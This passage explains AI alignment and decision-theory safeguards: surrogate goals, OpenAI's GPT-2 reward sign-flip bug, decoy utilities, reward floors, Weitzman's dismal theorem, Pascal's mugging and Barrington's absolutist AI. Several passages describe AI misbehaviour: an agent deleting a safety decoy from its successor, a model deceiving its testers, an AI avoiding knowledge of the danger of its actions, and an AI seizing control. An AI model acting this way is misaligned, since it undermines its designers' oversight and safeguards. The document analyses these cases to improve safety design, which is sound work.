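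Baumann also found a conflict between two of his requirements. People often judge what an agent cares about by watching what it does. Alice constantly avoids danger, so Bob can see that she wants to live. If she never uses any resources to prevent platinum spheres, he has little reason to believe that she fears them. She could waste some resources on preventing them to convince him, or, if she were an AI, he could inspect her design directly.

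Another problem is that the agent's owner no longer fears the threat. If burning money doesn't hurt Bob, he will want his agent to refuse every time, and a rival who expects this will go back to negative advertising. Bob therefore has to commit to not making his agent tougher, and prove that he has kept that commitment. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) accepts that people or AIs could undermine others' reasons to take part in such schemes.

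Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar decoy as protection against sign errors, objected that the agent wouldn't want to keep it. An agent that now fears platinum spheres has the same reason as before to choose a new decoy, or to delete the goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, though he admits it isn't clear how to build that in.

Threats might still be carried out against an agent that never gives in to them, though such an agent might seem simpler to build. In a discussion of DiGiovanni's agenda, defenders of this policy argued that committing to threaten such an agent would be irrational. The reply was that a threatener might commit earlier, while expecting the agent to follow some other policy, and would then carry out the threat when the agent refused to give in. A surrogate goal would make the threatener's mistake harmless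 if the threatener had targeted the surrogate.

### Agreements that make conflict less costly

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. Each player either dares or swerves. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player can also concede, getting 0 and giving the other 8. Nobody would normally concede, because swerving always gives a higher reward.

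Before they play, the two sign a contract. They will still choose to dare or swerve, but only by writing the choice on paper, and the contract turns each pair of choices into a different result. In most cases, one player concedes and the other shares the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they both really dare or both swerve. Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
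|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, one swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The contract only rescales each player's payoffs, so both players should choose as they would have without it, but each loses much less if they clash. Armstrong's cut-off shrinks only the worst losses, so it changes how large a threatened loss is compared with the loss from giving in to the demand.

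The contract works only if both players sign it in time. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource. If each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before discovering they are heading for a conflict.

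## Reversed reward signs and outcomes worse than extinction

An agent that can rank the worst possible outcomes has a description of them, and a small programming error could turn that description into its goal. If a plus sign became a minus, an outcome the designers scored at −10,000 would score +10,000. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in 2019, but the system could only write text.

### The language model that trained backwards

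Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. The method had three stages:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each passage, and a human labeller picked the best one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r.
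3. GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning to write continuations with high scores.

A model that is trained only to raise its score soon stops writing English. In a test with an automatic measure of cheerfulness and no other constraint, the output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original GPT-2's way of writing, so the full reward was

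r − βd

where d is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write the text than the original was, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce gibberish, because the reward becomes −r + βd and the model gains by abandoning natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left a reward of −r − βd. The table shows the effect on three kinds of text, with invented scores and β at 0.1:

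| Text | r | d | Intended reward | Reward reversed | Reward and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 50 | −6 | 6 | −4 |

With one reversal, gibberish earns the most. With two, the best text is fluent and has the lowest possible score from the reward model.

The labellers were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reversed model therefore quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

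The labellers may have unknowingly made the problem worse. In some of the experiments, people kept rating the model's output during training, and the researchers used the new ratings to retrain the reward model. If the faulty run worked this way, each explicit text that a labeller rejected made the reward model better at recognising such text, so the reversed reward favoured explicit text more reliably.

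The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post about the paper, calls the result "maximally bad output". It suggests that a labeller could have ended the run with something like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line.

The model had learned to write English before this training began, so it did not need to be taught how to produce bad text competently. The bug changed what the model used its writing ability for without affecting the ability itself.

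### Why outcomes worse than extinction are a special case

Yudkowsky (2017) had considered a much worse version of this error about two years earlier, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He published the article on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. In his usage, an AI poses a hyperexistential risk if it could cause an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

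Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that many people consider some lives worse than death, and that some choose euthanasia for that reason. They then extend the comparison to whole civilisations, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and nobody existing as 0. If the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones, the total is negative, so by this count extinction would have been better.

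Suppose designers write down everything people value as a function V and build an AI to maximise it. Flipping one sign would make the AI maximise −V instead, and it would seek the worst outcome that V describes. Yudkowsky's principle is that an AI's design should be far enough from any design that would produce such an outcome that no single simple error can turn one into the other. This also protects against extortion, since someone threatening the AI would also look for the outcome it ranks worst.

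Yudkowsky thinks designers of a very capable AI cannot keep the same distance from designs that would kill everyone, because anything powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. The best they can do about ordinary extinction is to prevent the errors that would cause it, just as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 gives 34 and not −34.

Far fewer AI goals lead to outcomes worse than extinction than to extinction itself. An AI with almost any simple goal might kill people to use their resources, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and suffering. It would generally need a goal that specifically involves suffering to do that. Designers can therefore stay well away from this danger and still build something useful, and Yudkowsky argues that the outcome is bad enough to justify this precaution even if its probability is tiny.

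Small mistakes other than sign errors could also matter. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one with completely different values. They mention people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to a belief like that.

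### A decoy that the agent would delete

Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy, much like the platinum sphere that Baumann proposed against threats. The AI's utility function becomes

U = V + W

where W makes the worst possible event a piece of paper with one particular, very long number written on it. Nobody would normally write that number, so the AI can ignore W in its daily work. If a stray cosmic ray reverses the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone dies, but the result is no worse than a universe full of paperclips.

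The decoy works only if the error reverses the sign of the whole of U. If it reverses only the sign of V, the AI maximises −V + W, so it pursues the worst outcome by human standards and avoids writing the number.

Even with the whole of U reversed, the patch faces the objection that Yudkowsky raised to surrogate goals, since a capable AI could drop W when it redesigns itself or builds a successor. Suppose V puts a world of torment at −10,000. The decoy has to be worse than that to attract a reversed agent, so W puts a universe full of the paper at −20,000. The AI estimates that its successor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a sign reversal. It can compare two designs:

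- **Keep W.** A reversed successor would make the paper, so the expected loss is 20,000/10,000 = 2.
- **Delete W.** A reversed successor would cause torment, so the expected loss is 10,000/10,000 = 1.

The AI deletes W because it considers the paper the worse outcome, and only W could ever cause that outcome. Deleting W restores the danger the designers were trying to remove.

Yudkowsky's second patch is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would probably happen at least once without interference. The AI then has a reason to keep W in its successor, because a successor without W would let the event happen. Suppose each occurrence lowers utility by 10 and preventing the natural one lowers it by 1. The expected loss is then 2 + 1 = 3 if the AI keeps W and 1 + 10 = 11 if it deletes W. A reversed successor would still prefer the decoy to torment if it could cause the event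 more than 1,000 times.

The weight has to be small enough that the AI spends little effort on the event, but large enough that a reversed AI would choose the event over torment. The AI might also get around the patch by finding another way to make the event permanently impossible, in which case it would again do better to delete W.

### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values, especially the part about fates worse than death. The AI would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects that its operators hadn't approved. This restriction resembles Turner's impact penalty. With its sign reversed, such a penalty would make the AI seek large effects, and the AI might well kill everyone, but nothing in the penalty would direct it toward causing suffering in particular.

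If the AI learns from examples that people have labelled, Yudkowsky suggests that the labellers give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". This puts a floor at extinction. The table compares four outcomes, with extinction at 0:

| Outcome | Full scale | Full scale, reversed | Floor at 0, then reversed | Reversed, then floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
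| People survive in poverty | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −10,000 | +10,000 | 0 | +10,000 |
| **The agent chooses** | Flourishing | Torment | Death or torment | Torment |

A reversed agent chooses torment over extinction unless a floor gives both the same reward, which leaves it with no preference between them. It would then probably choose extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes effort and they might escape or recover, but the floor doesn't guarantee this. Designers could make a reversed agent prefer extinction by scoring torment slightly higher, but an agent that worked correctly would then prefer torment.

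The last column shows why it matters when the agent applies the floor. If the agent calculates the full value of each outcome first and applies the floor afterwards, a sign error in the first step turns −10,000 into +10,000, which the floor doesn't change. Code that cuts off low values is therefore weaker protection than a system that never learned to tell torment from death, which is what Yudkowsky proposes.

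That kind of ignorance may be hard to achieve. In a comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, one reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. Yudkowsky accepts that even with a single label, a simple error might lead the AI to the full set of values. A system trained on a lot of human writing will know a lot about suffering anyway. But the single label can keep that knowledge out of the AI's goal, so that an error would have to do more than change a sign.

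### A goal that survives reversal

People discussing this problem online attribute a different solution to Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed the cut-off against extortion. The idea is to write a utility function that leads to a good world whether the agent maximises or minimises it.

The simplest version assigns a utility of 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another, and 0 to everything else. A maximiser aims for the first and a minimiser for the second. However, the agent has no preference among the other outcomes, so if it can't reach either excellent one, it doesn't care whether people flourish or suffer.

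The more practical version takes a utility function U that runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by X, a trivial feature of the world that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1. For example, X could be 1 when a lamp is on and −1 when it is off. With the table's utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, U is 1 for flourishing, about 0.991 for poverty, about 0.990 for extinction and 0 for torment.

An agent that maximises XU turns the lamp on and helps people flourish, which gives XU its highest possible value, 1. An agent that minimises XU also helps people flourish but turns the lamp off, which gives XU its lowest possible value, −1. Torment gives XU a value of 0, the worst result either agent can get once its lamp is set correctly. This is an advantage over a floor at extinction, because the agent still treats torment as far worse than death.

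But the agent would have to guard the lamp as carefully as it guards humanity. If somebody breaks the lamp so that it stays off, even an agent that works perfectly will maximise −U by making U equal to 0, which means torment.

Armstrong reportedly answers this by making X a historical fact, for example by fixing it ten seconds after the agent starts, so that breaking the lamp later makes no difference. This protects against a sign that was wrong from the beginning, as in OpenAI's bug, but not against one that changes later. If X is fixed at 1 and the sign then reverses, the agent maximises −U and again aims for a U of 0. To prevent torment in that case, the designers would have to give extinction and torment the same value, which brings back the floor.

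Whether either version works also depends on where the error occurs. If U is correct and something multiplies it by −1, the agent can reset X to compensate, as long as X isn't fixed yet. If the error is in the calculation of U, so that torment gets a value of 1 and flourishing gets 0, both the maximiser and the minimiser aim for torment. Mixed-up labels in the training data could cause this second kind of error. The method protects only against the first kind, and it is hard to know in advance which kind will occur.

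### Would a reversed system work at all?

Many sign errors would just break a system. An agent trained from scratch with a reversed reward will often fail to learn anything useful, or behave so badly early on that people switch it off. If the reversed term is a bonus for exploring, the agent may avoid trying anything new. GPT-2 would have produced nonsense if only the penalty in OpenAI's formula had changed sign.

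This argument is weaker for systems that are already capable before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-2 was one such system, and developers still usually train language models on large amounts of text first. In another case, a drug-discovery company deliberately changed its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along with many molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. It worked well in reverse because it had already learned to recognise toxicity in order to avoid it.

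Developers can catch most errors of this kind by testing a model regularly during training. A model that answers every question with obscenities would fail its first test, and it couldn't hide the problem unless it had already learned to deceive its testers. OpenAI's researchers found their error as soon as they looked at the results, and nobody seems to have been seriously harmed.

After training, a language model normally acts without computing its reward, so there is no single sign left to reverse. The danger is greater for an agent that scores plans with an explicit utility function every time it acts, because a changed setting or a memory fault could suddenly reverse its behaviour. Designers can store several copies of the sign and make the agent stop if the copies differ. This takes little effort and would prevent many accidents, though serious accidents often happen because several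 safeguards fail at once.

A harmful reversal in a very powerful system therefore seems unlikely. OpenAI's bug is good evidence that such errors happen and can leave a system competent, but it provides little evidence about how often people would miss one in a system they knew to be dangerous.

### What the agent no longer prevents

With a reward floor at extinction, the loss from extinction is still large compared with ordinary gains, so the agent refuses shortcuts that might kill everyone. But it no longer has any reason to prevent outcomes below the floor. A reader on Arbital pointed out that if such an AI had to choose between everyone dying and something worse, it wouldn't care which happened, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

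The floor also has the same flaw as Armstrong's cut-off. If everyone is about to die, the agent will accept a 99% chance of torment for a 1% chance of letting people flourish.

Outcomes worse than extinction might also come about without AI. Sotala and Gloor describe a future in which competition rewards whichever minds work hardest, and the hardest workers are miserable. People could also use advanced technology for cruelty on a huge scale. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with good values could prevent almost any such outcome if it became the world's single highest authority. A superintelligence with a floor at extinction would have much less reason to prevent them.

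The floor's value depends on two probabilities. Let s be the chance that the agent's reward sign is reversed and the agent still works well enough to cause an outcome worse than extinction. Let t be the chance that such an outcome would happen anyway and that only an agent with the full scale would prevent it. If a reversed agent with the floor would cause extinction but nothing worse, the floor makes the worst outcomes less likely only when s is greater than t. With s at one in a million and t at one in 10,000, the full scale is 100 times as likely to prevent such an outcome as to cause one. Nobody has good estimates of either number, but designers can reduce s by checking their code, which strengthens the case for the full scale.

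For the limited AI Yudkowsky has in mind, t is probably close to zero. Such an AI carries out tasks its operators have chosen and doesn't look for disasters to prevent. If the operators learn of a terrible danger, they can tell the AI to stop it without teaching the AI how much worse than death that danger would be. The drawback applies mainly to a superintelligence that people expect to notice and prevent such dangers by itself.

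As a further safeguard, Sotala and Gloor suggest giving the AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. The fallback could be as modest as giving people more time to work out what the AI's goals should be. They warn against making the fallback "reduce suffering", because a rival AI could then create suffering to force the AI to obey.

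## Choosing a floor when the worst case has no clear limit

A designer who knows a hazard well can work out the smallest penalty that will keep an agent away from it. Armstrong's cut-off against threats also has a reference point, just below the worst natural disaster. Neither approach works for some hazards, such as an engineered pandemic, because nobody knows how bad one could get or how quickly the probability falls as the damage rises. The designer's choice of floor may then determine what the agent does, but without a floor, the agent would weigh every disaster at its full size and might be unable to compare its options.

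### When the cap decides the policy

A hypothetical hazard has a 10% chance of causing a loss each year. The chance that the loss exceeds x is 0.1 when x is below 1, and 0.1/√x when x is above 1. Economists call this a fat tail, because the probability of extreme losses falls slowly. If the agent counts every loss above a cap M as M, its expected loss is 0.2√M − 0.1. The last column of the table shows a tail that falls faster, where the chance of exceeding x is 0.1/x² when x is above 1.

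| Cap | Chance of a loss above the cap (0.1/√x) | Expected loss (0.1/√x) | Expected loss (0.1/x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.9 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 19.9 | 0.200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 199.9 | 0.200 |

With the slowly falling tail, a safeguard that removes the hazard for 10 a year is worth buying only if the cap is above about 2,550. With no cap, the expected loss is infinite, so the agent would give up everything it has for the safeguard. It would give up just as much for a safeguard that removed only a millionth of the hazard, because a millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

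Past losses are little help in setting the cap. With a cap of 1,000,000, the part of the losses above 10,000 accounts for 90% of the expected loss, but a century of records has about a 90% chance of containing no loss above 10,000.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued about this problem in detail. They weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage the cuts would prevent, and recommend the policy with the highest expected utility. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that small chances of extreme warming can dominate this calculation. Its main result, the dismal theorem, has two ingredients.

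The first is a utility function with no lower limit. Weitzman measures welfare by consumption, roughly everything people use and enjoy, after subtracting climate damage. He sets today's level at 1. In the standard formula, utility falls more and more steeply as consumption shrinks. With a typical degree of risk aversion, the utility of consumption C is −1/C, so a fall from 1 to 0.1 lowers utility from −1 to −10, and a fall to 0.001 lowers it to −1,000.

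The second ingredient is a fat tail, which Weitzman derives from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. Economists often assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very improbable, but they have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the evidence gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. Weitzman shows that the same happens with many other starting curves.

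He then asks how much people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra unit of consumption. An extra unit would do an enormous amount of good in a ruined future. The table assumes ten observations, a standard starting assumption about the curve's width, and a utility of −1/C. It uses the approximate formula for the far tail, and all figures are relative to the first row.

| Consumption falls to | Likelihood | Good done by an extra unit | Likelihood × good |
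|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 2,048 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 million | 0.24 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1 in 8.6 billion | 100 trillion | 11,600 |

The product falls at first and then grows without limit. More observations delay the turning point, but no finite number prevents it. The sum over all possible futures is therefore infinite, and so is the amount people should give up for the extra unit. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman treats this as equivalent to saying people should be willing to spend all their output to avoid the disaster.

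### A floor based on the value of survival

No government can act on an infinite answer, so Weitzman adds a floor. He assumes that people die if consumption falls below some level D, and that nothing worse can happen to them. To find D, he uses a number λ (lambda), based on how much extra consumption people require to accept a small risk of death. Research on individuals suggests that λ is roughly 100, which means a person will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in return for 1% more consumption.

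With a utility of −1/C, D is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% when λ is 100. If we shift the utility scale so that today's utility is 0, death has a utility of −λ, so λ is also the distance from today's utility down to the floor.

A climate catastrophe might end a civilisation and not just one life, so Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher than 100. He uses 1,000 as an example, and doubts that anyone can estimate the figure to better than a factor of ten. He calculates that with λ at 1,000, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formulas give the other rows:

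| λ | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | 98% |

So a change within his own margin of error is enough to move the answer from giving up a third of consumption to giving up nearly all of it. Weitzman sees the real lesson of the theorem as this dependence on a limit that nobody knows how to set, which remains even though limiting losses or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity.

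He doesn't think every hazard has this problem. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, which makes a fat tail less likely. He considers climate change much more worrying because people have so little experience of rapid, extreme warming. From 22 published studies and a rough allowance for effects such as methane release, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures unbelievably crude. He also lists "runaway computer systems" among other disasters that might be comparable, but doesn't analyse them.

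### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose own models supported tightening emissions limits gradually, was the best-known critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of situations. He extended the argument in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus's clearest objection concerns the missing limit on utility. Suppose people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function, without a floor, implies that they should pay however improbable the asteroid is, even at odds of 10⁻²⁰. Nordhaus calls this unrealistic, and says that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of total ruin if preventing it would be prohibitively expensive.

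He also pointed out that a fat tail alone doesn't produce an infinite answer, because the probability of a disaster may shrink fast enough to offset the growing harm. To check whether it does, he collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. He estimated how quickly larger falls become rarer, and concluded that the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if people were about twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumes.

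This is good evidence about recessions, wars and revolutions, but much weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because every country in the data could still trade with others or receive aid. The data also can't include a disaster that would have left nobody to record it.

Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. But Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature wouldn't settle how bad the worst case could be, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

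The most useful part of Nordhaus's reply for choosing a reward floor is a test that he illustrates with earthquakes. A city first plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and forbids building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis with earthquakes that have a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the safe distance settles at some figure, the city can ignore anything rarer. If the distance keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, there is no best policy.

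A designer could test a floor in the same way, by repeatedly making it ten times deeper and checking whether the agent's choices change. In the capped-loss example, the agent will accept a loss of up to 19.9 to get the safeguard when the cap is 10,000, and up to 199.9 when the cap is 1,000,000, so its choices keep changing. With the faster-falling tail, any cap above 100 gives nearly the same answer. The test shows whether the designer needs to justify the floor carefully, but it can't provide the justification.

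### What people can do about the worst outcomes

Nordhaus also objected that the dismal theorem contains no policies. A terrible outcome affects a choice only if the choice changes the probability of that outcome. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) examines a related objection from other critics, that the infinite answer applies only to the first unit people set aside for the future. If they can set aside 5% of today's consumption with certainty, future consumption can't fall below 0.05, and utility can't fall below −20. The safe reserve therefore acts as a floor, and the best amount to save is finite.

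But no such reserve may exist for climate change, because a catastrophe could destroy whatever people set aside. Millner therefore lets spending change the probabilities of different temperatures without making any outcome certain. In his example, the probability density at a temperature rise of T falls in proportion to T^(−g) for large T, and consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ). With a risk aversion of η (eta), the calculation has a finite answer only if

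g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With γ at 2, as in Nordhaus's climate model, and η at 2, as Weitzman assumes, g has to be above 3 to avoid the problem. One published estimate of the climate's sensitivity has a g of 2. Policy spending can still solve the problem by raising g above 3, but it may have to thin the tail a lot.

Millner finds the criticism of the utility function more convincing. Other standard functions give finite answers even with fat tails, and with plausible settings the extremes make little difference. Millner thinks this leaves an ethical question about how bad we should consider a catastrophe to be for society.

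Asking people how large a loss can be doesn't necessarily provide a limit. Millner shows that the loss to society can be unlimited even if every person's own loss has a limit. This could happen, for example, if half the people in a very large population put the worst possible loss at 2, a quarter at 4, an eighth at 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, so the average grows with the number of groups. If a designer averaged people's floors, a few extremely risk-averse people might determine the result.

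### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Counting deaths among people now alive gives a natural limit of about eight billion, but including everyone who might live in the future removes that limit. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation, which starts from a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² happy lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people. The paper notes that this follows if value rises in proportion to the number of lives, but that another version of expected-utility theory lets value rise as slowly as one likes.

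Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, is a more extreme case. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh its low probability. An agent that favours simple explanations, as AIXI does, might assign a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ to a story that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The stranger can write 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with a few symbols, and a loss of that size at that probability has an expected value of −10⁶⁹⁹.

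Refusing to deal with strangers doesn't solve the problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable world that fits its evidence. Under mild conditions on those probabilities, if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined, because the probabilities shrink too slowly for the sum to settle on any value. The agent therefore has no best action in any decision, including everyday ones such as what to have for lunch.

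If utility has an upper and a lower limit, expected utility is always defined, but the agent becomes nearly indifferent between disasters close to the lower limit. Suppose a loss of x lowers utility by x/(1 + x/1,000,000). Small losses count almost in full, but a loss of ten million lowers utility by about 909,000 and a loss of a billion by about 999,000. The agent would rather take a 90% chance of losing a billion than lose ten million for certain.

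An agent will find it hard to avoid both letting tiny chances of huge losses outweigh certain small ones and accepting a much larger disaster to make it slightly less likely. Suppose we start with a certain loss of 1, then make the loss ten times as large and multiply its probability by 0.99. Most people would say that this makes things worse. If every such change makes things worse, then after 2,000 changes, a two-in-a-billion chance of losing 10²⁰⁰⁰ is worse than losing 1 for certain, and further changes give the same result for any probability, however small. Philosophers call this fanaticism. If some change doesn't make things worse, the agent will accept a disaster ten times as large to make it 1% less likely. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present a similar dilemma about gains in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). The agent can avoid both problems only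 by letting A be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the first option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments is that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), would instead treat very small probabilities as zero. Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary, and he has a point in the capped-loss example. Ignoring probabilities below 0.1% is much like setting the cap at 10,000, while ignoring only those below 0.01% is much like setting it at 1,000,000.

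For an agent that people have to rely on, limited utility seems to be a smaller problem than unlimited utility. Unlimited utility can spoil every choice, while limited utility leads to bad choices between enormous disasters, which the agent should rarely have to make.

### Forbidding an act outright

A designer could also forbid certain acts, whatever the agent expects to gain from them. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes this as a safeguard in case an AI's goals are wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would ever want an AI to kill millions of innocent people, and a 1% chance that flawed goals would lead it to do so. If the AI decides to kill them, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that its goals are wrong, so a ban would almost always help.

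Barrington's agent first compares how seriously each option is expected to violate its duties, and considers ordinary value only to break ties. This differs from giving violations a large penalty, which a large enough gain can always outweigh.

Nearly every act carries some risk, so a ban on any risk of killing would stop the agent from driving to a shop. A ban only on acts that are certain to kill would permit a 99% risk of killing someone. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.001 deaths, a drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person counts as zero, and the agent decides whether to go based on ordinary value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts as 1,000 deaths, so the agent refuses. A rule that ignored all one-in-a-million chances would treat the two risks alike.

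Rounding also helps when every option breaks the rule. Suppose two options have expected deaths of 0.01234 and 0.01233, and the first would also cure a billion headaches. Without rounding, the agent has to choose the second, but rounding makes both figures 0.012, so it chooses the first. If the figures were 0.012501 and 0.012499, however, they would round to 0.013 and 0.012, and no number of cured headaches would justify the first option. Barrington accepts such thresholds, since an agent that always allowed benefits to justify extra risk would just be maximising expected value.

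The designer still has to choose the size of the rounding step, which Barrington says depends on the context. This may be no easier than choosing a floor. Rounding also doesn't solve the problem of fat tails. If the losses in the capped-loss example were deaths and had no cap, the expected violation would be infinite, and the agent couldn't rank two options with infinite expected violations.

An agent could also split a forbidden risk into permitted ones. The same rounding step would treat a 0.0004 chance of killing someone as zero, but 1,000 acts that each carry that chance have about a 33% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent would then need a reliable record of its past risks, and designers would have to decide whether a thousand copies of it share one record or each keep their own.

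Barrington's rule can also make an agent's choice depend on what it doesn't know. In one of his examples, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only scare her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he would never pull the trigger, because he would be either killing Amber or scaring her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull it to prevent the other deaths.

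Barrington argues that this isn't irrational for someone who cares about duties as well as outcomes. But Ronnie would do better by his own standards if he didn't look in the chamber, so an AI that follows the same rule could have a reason to avoid finding out whether its actions are dangerous.

To train such an agent, Barrington suggests punishing it for taking an unacceptable risk even if nothing goes wrong. If a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the agent loses reward for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Another method has one program propose actions and a second veto the dangerous ones, much like the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained. Both methods require a good description of the forbidden act. Barrington warns that an AI with a badly written ban on killing might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

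A ban is most useful against a seizure of control. If an agent's possible losses have no floor, no finite penalty is sure to stop it from taking over to prevent a disaster, but a ban still can. But a ban doesn't determine how much the agent should spend on flood defences. Barrington's agent decides that by expected value, so it still needs a scale for losses.
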